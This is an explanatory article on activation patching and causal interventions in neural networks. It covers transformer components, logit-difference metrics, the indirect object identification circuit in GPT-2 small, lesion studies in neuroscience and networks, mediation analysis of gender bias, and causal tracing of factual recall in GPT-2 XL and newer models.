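# Activation Patching and Causal Interventions for Locating Computation in Neural Networks

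## What activation patching does

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the network, overwrites one of its internal values (an *activation*) partway through the computation, usually with the value from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that this part of the network matters for whatever differs between the two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to understand the "computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities" (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Variants are called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Researchers apply the method mostly to language models built as transformers,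 whose layout makes it easy to carry out.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). An embedding table turns each token into a long vector, and a stack of layers then refines the vector at every position. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The model makes a prediction at every position, but most patching experiments look only at the last one, where it predicts the token that follows the text.

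Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector and compares it with the *key* vectors from only that position and earlier ones. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, and the head sums the *value* vectors from those positions using these weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of a head as moving information from one token's vector to another's. The second part, the *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the activations of individual *neurons*, and multiplies those by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

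Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a position is the *residual stream*. At any depth the stream is simply the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For the last position this gives a formula that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

logits = (embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

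Each attention head's contribution is a separate vector of known dimension. An experimenter can replace it with another vector of the same dimension just before it is added to the residual stream, then let the computation continue. The weights and everything the earlier layers added to the stream stay the same, but later components recompute their outputs from the altered sum. *Layer normalization* rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding. The scale depends on the whole vector, so contributions to the logits are strictly additive only while that scale stays fixed.

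### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
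3. In the *patched run*, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the clean run.

If the third run gives "Paris", the patched activation carried enough of the difference between the two landmarks to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues copied the residual stream at layer 20 over the token "Tower" into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Experimenters can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results.

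A simpler experiment is to delete the component's output and see how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why using a second prompt is usually better. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts, for example that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation does damage if the model's answer depends on any of these. With patching, the pair of prompts determines which facts the experiment tests. Swapping in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original sentence picks out the parts of the model that deal with language.

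To compare components, the experimenter needs a number. A common choice is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in all three runs. Because softmax exponentiates, a logit difference of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as likely as "Rome", and a difference of −3 reverses the odds. The normalized effect of a patch is then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

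If the clean run has a logit difference of 3, the corrupted run −3, and the patched run 0, the effect is (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch recovered half of the gap. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that restores the clean logit difference scores 1. The score is below 0 if the patch pushes the answer further towards "Rome", and above 1 if it raises the logit difference above the clean run's.

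The 0.5 in this example corresponds to a logit difference of 0, where the two cities are equally likely. A patch could produce this result by moving real information about the Eiffel Tower or by disrupting the computation so badly that the model no longer favours either city. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each city's logit as well.

Experimenters usually repeat the patched run for each component and average the score over many prompt pairs. A full sweep takes one forward pass per component (*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads, so sweeping them takes 144 patched runs for every pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs. In much larger models, the compute required becomes an obstacle, and researchers often use gradient-based approximations instead.

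### The network as a causal graph

The language of causal inference clarifies what the score measures. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a causal graph. Each activation is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first is used directly to compute the second. The prompt comes from outside the graph and determines every activation in it.

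An intervention, written do(Z = z′), cuts the node Z off from its inputs and fixes its value at z′. Every node downstream of Z then takes the value that results. A patched run is an intervention in which z′ comes from the clean run. Researchers in a neural network setting have two advantages that are rare in medicine or economics: they know the whole graph, including every parameter, and an intervention takes only one forward pass. However, they have to work out what the nodes represent, because nobody assigned them meanings in advance.

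*Agentic Large Language Models* says that patching permits "definitive causal claims". This is fair for the narrow claim that putting a particular value into a particular component on a particular prompt changed the output by a measured amount. A claim about what the component does in general needs further evidence.

Three kinds of effect recur throughout the literature. Let Y be the output, such as a logit difference, and let z be the value of Z without intervention.

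- The *total effect* of changing z to z′ is the full change in Y when everything downstream of Z is free to respond.
- The *direct effect* is the change in Y when Z takes the value z′ but every other component keeps the value it had in the undisturbed run. Only the path from Z straight to the output carries the change.
- The *indirect effect* is the change in Y when the direct path still carries z, while the components in between take the values they would have had after the change.

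Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, which need not equal the sum of its direct and indirect effects because later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. A component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token, because it can affect that prediction only through an attention head that carries its information there. A component's depth also matters. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effect of ablating the very last layers was almost entirely direct.

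The terms can be confusing because many papers call the result of a patching experiment an *indirect* effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe patching as an estimate of the "natural indirect effect", and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses "causal indirect effect" for the change in the right answer's probability when a head receives its average clean activation. These papers treat the change of prompt as the cause, so its effect through the component is indirect. McGrath and colleagues treat the change in the component itself as the cause, which makes the same kind of measurement a total effect.

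### Direct logit attribution

Measuring a component's direct effect on the logits does not require a patched run. Because the formula above is a sum, each component's share of a logit is the dot product of its output vector and the unembedding column for that token. Calculating these shares is called *direct logit attribution*. A component's contribution to a logit difference is its share of the first logit minus its share of the second. For example, if a head's output at the last position gives 2.0 with the column for "Paris" and 0.5 with the column for "Rome", the head adds 1.5 to the logit difference. One ordinary forward pass is enough to calculate this contribution for every head and MLP block.

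McGrath and colleagues show that, if the final normalization scale is held at its value from the undisturbed run, a component's attribution equals the direct effect of replacing its output with zeros, except for the sign. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the direct effect is the attribution of the new output minus that of the old one.

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. A head may write a vector that doesn't directly affect the logits for "Paris" or "Rome" but that a later head depends on to find the right city. The first head's attribution is then close to zero, even though patching it could change the answer.

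### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The example researchers return to most often is *indirect object identification* (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

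Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a *circuit* of 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. The table follows the example sentence through six of the classes. It omits the backup heads, which take over only after the researcher disables other heads.

| Class of head | Works at | Attends mainly to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
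| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | information about "John", for the induction heads |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | where the first "John" stands, and that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same signal, by a different route |
| S-inhibition | the last token | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
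| Name mover | the last token | "Mary" | the name "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | the last token | "Mary" | the opposite, which lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues found four S-inhibition heads, numbered 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 by layer and then head, both counted from zero. These heads act on the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' contribution to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect.

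The evidence for the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) includes a direct test of copying. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a name, and that name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads exist because hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.

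The circuit shows why the kinds of effect need separate names. Name movers act directly on the logits, so direct logit attribution finds them. S-inhibition heads affect the prediction through the name movers. Duplicate token and induction heads work at the second "John", several tokens before the end, so they cannot affect the prediction directly. The account is incomplete because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP blocks intact. Disabling any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

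### Exploratory sweeps and confirmatory tests

Heimersheim and Nanda separate two uses of patching. In an *exploratory* sweep, the researcher patches components one at a time, with no firm hypothesis, to see which might be involved. In a *confirmatory* test, the researcher starts from a proposed circuit, patches many components at once, and checks whether the behaviour survives or fails as it should if the proposal is correct.

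A patching sweep can easily miss important components. Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small in turn on IOI prompts and flagged those whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. All the flagged heads belonged to the published circuit, but with logit difference as the measure, they found only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. Wang and colleagues had found more of the circuit by working backwards from the logits, testing single connections and inspecting what each head attends to.

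In their main confirmatory test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This strongly supports the claim that these heads can produce most of that performance. It gives weaker support for this exact list of heads, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on the same test. The smaller circuit fared worse when they disabled further heads inside it.

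Another problem with measuring effects one at a time is that an effect may depend on the state of other components. If patching a head shifts the logit difference by 0.5, the shift may be different once an earlier head has changed. A sweep generally doesn't test this, because it never changes both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) raise this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* and test it on the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers. They measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output with and without a change to the S-inhibition head. In the median run, the two measurements differed by only 2.62% of the effect's typical size, so for that link, at least, the effect measured alone still holds when the earlier head changes.

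## Where the method came from: brain lesions, network ablations and mediation analysis

Activation patching combines lesion studies from neuroscience with mediation analysis from statistics. Neuroscientists have long damaged or silenced parts of the brain to find out what those parts do. Statisticians developed mediation analysis to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Researchers first applied the lesion method to artificial networks by deleting units, and later began swapping in values computed on other inputs.

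### Inferring function from damage

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. *A robust role for motor cortex* credits Broca's studies with starting a long tradition of matching the site of an injury to the lost ability. Experimenters' lesions were often crude. Knives, suction and heat also destroy nerve fibres that only pass through a region, so the deficit may come from another area losing its connections.

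Even when a lesion is clean, the lost ability may simply be more demanding than those that survive, in which case damage in many places would affect it first. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named a more informative pattern *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse. For example, people with phonological dyslexia can read irregular words such as "yacht" but struggle to sound out invented words, while people with surface dyslexia can have the opposite problem. Difficulty alone cannot explain both conditions. Tim Shallice, who examined this reasoning at length in a 1988 book, warned that a system without separate modules might also produce double dissociations.

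Other evidence suggested that some functions have no single location. In the 1920s Karl Lashley removed varying amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The rats made more errors when he removed more tissue, but which part he removed made little difference. A small lesion may therefore do little harm even if the damaged tissue normally contributes to the task.

Redundancy can also hide a contribution. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently removing either one causes only a temporary deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who removed one area at a time and waited for recovery might conclude that neither was involved. The IOI study found the same kind of redundancy in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small.

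A lesion can also make an area look more important than it is. Damage to one area can cause a temporary loss of function in distant, intact tissue, an effect that the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named *diaschisis* in 1914. The damaged area may therefore not have performed the lost function.

### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested this possibility with two learned skills that survive permanent lesions. For one of them, they trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements for this task and keeps it after losing its motor cortex. But when they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance fell sharply. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one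 of these rats, and ten days after that it performed as well as before.

The second skill was the courtship song of zebra finches. Birds with permanent lesions in an area called Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with muscimol in Nif produced highly variable, unstructured sounds, like birds that have lost HVC, the area that controls the song's timing. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, so Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost over 80% of Nif, HVC's resting activity dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. The song was reliably normal by the second day.

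Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish *permissive* from *instructive* roles. An instructive area supplies information that the behaviour needs, while a permissive area supplies none but has to be active for the behaviour to appear. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery after a lesion doesn't always settle which role an area had, because another area may have compensated. In these experiments the animals recovered without practising the skill, so relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery.

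Ablating a component of a trained network resembles the injection more than the permanent lesion. The weights stay fixed, so later components cannot adjust to the unfamiliar input they receive. A large drop in performance shows that they needed something from the ablated component, but they may only have needed its output to stay in the usual range. Patching in the component's output from a similar prompt is a better test of whether they needed the particular information in the original output.

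A network trained further after an ablation is the closest counterpart to an animal that has recovered from a lesion. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that one image classifier recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. This shows that the network can learn to do without those filters, but not what they did before the ablation.

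### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists have no complete account of how a brain works against which to check the conclusion of a lesion study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, for which such an account exists. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours. They forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

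Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 stopped none. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it requires that operation before the first frame. Someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude from the 186 that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

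An ablation that breaks one task and leaves two others intact is therefore weak evidence that the component is specialized for that task. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from lesions if they could control exactly which code the processor was running. Pairs of prompts that differ in one respect serve a similar purpose in language models, although a behaviour such as IOI still involves several operations.

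The type of lesion matters too. A transistor stuck "on" can send a wrong signal to its neighbours, so some failures may come from that signal rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function. An ablation that fixes a component at a constant value has the same ambiguity.

### Early lesions in artificial networks

Some of the first researchers to lesion artificial networks wanted to explain the symptoms of human patients. People with *deep dyslexia* make semantic errors when reading aloud, such as "sleep" for NIGHT, and usually also visual errors, such as "sandals" for SCANDAL. The standard diagrams of separate processing stages did not explain well why the two kinds of error occur together. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a recurrent network to convert the letters of a word into features of its meaning, then removed units and connections. The damaged network made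 both kinds of error, along with mixed errors such as "skirt" for SHIRT (Plaut and Shallice, *Deep Dyslexia*, 1993).

Hinton and Shallice produced this combination of symptoms by damaging almost any part of the network. The pattern came from how the whole network had learned to map spelling to meaning, so it was weak evidence of where the damage was. Plaut and Shallice tested other architectures and training procedures and traced the pattern to general properties of such networks, including their tendency to settle into the stored meaning of a word even when damage has distorted the input.

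Later studies used ablation to ask which units an image classifier depends on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed units at zero and measured the damage. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. Their measure of this was

selectivity = (mean activation for the top class − mean for all other classes) / (sum of the two means)

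A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one with the same average activation for every class scores 0. Selectivity poorly predicted the damage from ablating a unit. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

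Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the result depends on whether accuracy is averaged over all classes or measured on each one. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit caused a drop above 10% on at least one class. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest drop on any single class.

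The two findings are compatible, and they complicate the lesson from the microprocessor. Researchers can mistake a general-purpose part for a specialized one if they test too few behaviours, but they can also miss a specialized part if they average over too many.

### Mediation analysis and gender bias in GPT-2

Deleting a unit removes everything it carries, so it doesn't isolate how much of one particular difference between inputs passes through the unit. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measures this using a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is a *mediator* because part of the drug's total effect goes through it.

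Vig and colleagues treated the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. Their outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Four runs separate the effects:

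| Run | Word in the prompt | Mediator's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | nurse |
| Total effect | man | man |
| Direct effect | man | nurse |
| Indirect effect | nurse | man |

Each effect is the run's ratio divided by the baseline ratio, minus 1. The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect comes from an ordinary patched run. "Direct" has a broader meaning here than in the previous section, because it covers every route that bypasses the chosen mediator, including routes through other components.

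To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention from this pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

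Vig and colleagues described the effects as sparse. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the result for all 144 reflects opposing contributions that partly cancel.

Patching only 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embedding or the first layer. This makes sense because the experimenters patched neurons at the position of the profession word, where replacing the whole embedding would amount to changing the word.

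Vig and colleagues also compared separate interventions with joint ones. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They took this as evidence that neurons amplify one another.

Part of the gap may come from how they measured the effect, which was as the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio grows exponentially with the logit difference. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and do not interact. Each one alone multiplies the ratio by 2.7, an effect of 1.7, so the separate effects sum to about 7. Together they multiply it by 55, an effect of 54. The effects for heads were much smaller, and at that scale the exponential is close to a straight line. Vig and colleagues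 report that their findings were robust to other measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which need not hold in a nonlinear model. The total equals the sum if switching the heads' attention changes the ratio by the same amount whether the prompt contains "she" or "he". The main patterns also appeared in two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In BERT, which fills in missing words, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

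### One operation, many names

In 2020 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced *interchange interventions*, which also copy internal values from one input's run into another's but start from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. The hypothesis predicts what the output should be after each swap, so the experiment can provide evidence against it as well as locate important components.

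In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, which removed the need for a matching second prompt. They corrupted the original prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the right answer.

The IOI study by Wang and colleagues, also from 2022, extended the method from single components to a whole circuit. It introduced path patching, which changes what one component passes to chosen receivers while leaving its other connections unchanged. That year, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed *causal scrubbing*. This method swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

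Zhang and Nanda treat interchange intervention, causal tracing and representation denoising as other names for activation patching. Terminology varies partly because the researchers came from different fields. "Ablation" and "lesion" come from neuroscience, "mediation" comes from causal inference in statistics, and "interchange" is used in work that compares a network with an explicit algorithm.

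The names still have different connotations. "Causal tracing" often implies that noise was added to the embeddings, and "interchange intervention" often implies that the swap tests a hypothesis. "Resample ablation" usually means putting activations from another prompt into a clean run to see what breaks, whereas causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers.

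## Causal tracing: locating factual recall with noised inputs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to look for where a language model recalls facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They wanted to know which layers and which words of the prompt the model needs to get from the landmark's name to the city.

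### The procedure

Causal tracing uses the usual three runs, but random noise takes the place of a second prompt. For the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the token embeddings. The rest of the prompt is intact, so the model still receives the information that the sentence is about a location. In the third run, the experimenter adds the same noise again and restores one activation to its clean value.

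The total effect is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues define an activation's indirect effect as the probability after restoring that activation minus the corrupted probability. They averaged both effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, with ten noise samples per fact. The noise has to be large, because noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings hardly changed the model's answers and left almost nothing to restore.

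### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and Meng and colleagues give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring clean activations helped most at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. The upper-layer result was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last token of the prompt. The table shows the largest average gains, with layers counted from zero.

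| Restored activations | Position | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

A single vector at layer 15 thus recovered almost half of the total effect. (An appendix to the paper gives a lower figure for this vector, equivalent to a gain of 6.5 points.) But the residual stream at that depth holds everything the earlier layers have written there, so the result shows where information about the subject is present, not which component supplied it. One would also expect a peak in the middle layers at any position that gathers information and passes it on. Restoring a vector in the first layers has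 less effect because attention has moved little information from "Space" to the end of the name, and restoring one in the last layers has less effect because heads at the end of the prompt have already read the corrupted version.

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block generally had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the MLP and attention rows of the table show the results for these windows.

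A further experiment tested the role of the MLP blocks more directly by restoring a single state at the last subject token, as before, while holding all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs did not produce this pattern. The early states apparently matter because later MLP blocks take them as input and add something to the residual stream. In higher layers, the stream already contains whatever those blocks added.

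From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts while processing the last token of the subject. In their account, each block reads a vector that identifies the subject and outputs properties the model has memorized about that subject. These properties accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well. They tested the hypothesis by editing the weights of one block, although whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit is a separate question.

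Some prompts differed from the average pattern. In the prompt about the developer of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and in the one about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it was "Mitsubishi". In some prompts where the model had little confidence, no token in the subject stood out.

### The same facts with matched prompts

Meng and colleagues found much the same pattern with other kinds of noise, including noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Zhang and Nanda used real second prompts instead of noise. From the original datasets, they selected 145 pairs of prompts that had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts.

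When the embeddings were noised, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time, had an effect that peaked clearly near layer 16. With token replacement, this peak largely disappeared, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noising as with token replacement. GPT-2 large showed a similar discrepancy.

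Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation because it produces embeddings unlike any seen in training. They found signs of this disruption in the attention heads on IOI prompts. Strong noise can also remove the information that the subject is a landmark, whereas replacing one landmark with another preserves it. Restoring an MLP output in a noised run may therefore help by supplying the general category as well as the particular landmark.

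They do not conclude that the noised results are illusory, and noise does not always give the sharper peak. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave a concentration up to four times as strong as noise did on addition and subtraction, while the two methods gave nearly the same result on multiplication.

The middle-layer peak depends heavily on how the input is corrupted. The prominence of the last subject token also depends partly on the metric, since the token stands out less with logit difference than with probability. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs avoids one weakness of the peak, because it restored single states rather than windows. But it still relied on noise, and Zhang and Nanda did not repeat it with their prompt pairs.

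### Why a window can exceed the sum of its layers

The plotted MLP effect "at layer 17" is the joint effect of restoring layers 13 to 22. A single influential layer would fall inside ten successive windows, so it would look like a broad region of importance. To test for other effects of using windows, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers acted independently, this sum should match the effect of restoring them together.

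With noised inputs and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers jointly gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, those obtained by summing the single-layer effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons. The first is that when an experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLP blocks around it still write corrupted information into the residual stream. If this interference is enough to keep the answer wrong, restoring any one layer achieves little, while restoring the whole window removes much of the interference at once. The second is that the layers may do something together that none can do alone, such as greatly boosting the correct answer. The excess would mostly reflect the noise under the first explanation and how the model recalls the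 fact under the second, but the comparison does not distinguish between them.

The probability scale could also contribute, because probabilities are not linear in the logits. It is unlikely to explain everything, since joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the combinations of window size, corruption and measure, even when the measure was logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

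Changing how the input is corrupted can reveal the effects of single layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports tracing GPT-2 XL with the subject's embeddings replaced by a trained constant vector. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8% when restored alone. These figures support a sharply localized late site, but they provide no evidence about the MLP blocks at the subject.

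### Factual recall in newer models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the noised experiment on models newer than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. It tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers, and a late site where the model predicts the answer. The early peak was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident.

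Park and Jo also needed windows of layers, because single layers had little effect. Their traces therefore extend the original finding to other models but do not resolve the objections to the procedure. Two further analyses, one using gradients and one disabling MLP blocks, identified the same region, so it is less likely that noise alone produced the result.

The early site depends on how the subject enters the model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both sites in every text model tested, using a gradient-based approximation to patching. In LLaVA-style vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, only the late site appeared.

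Researchers agree less on the role of attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) used noised embeddings to trace factual recall in 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, the early effect at the last subject token came from MLP blocks. In Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect, which exceeded that of the MLP blocks in the smaller models.

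When Choe and colleagues froze components at their corrupted values, however, the MLP blocks again appeared to matter more. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, freezing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the restoration effect by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. They argue that information can bypass a single frozen attention layer, so they also zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token. Zeroing early attention in the Qwen models sharply reduced the share of predicted words related to the subject. They conclude that these models store many facts in early attention.

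The results are also consistent with early attention assembling a name from its tokens and MLP blocks then looking up the facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that early attention also had a strong effect in GPT-J, but freezing it suggested that it was not an important mediator of recall. The paper's explanation is that the attention layers were recognizing the subject's name. If the same is true of Qwen, blocking early attention would prevent recall even if the facts are stored elsewhere, because the model could not combine "Space" and "Needle".

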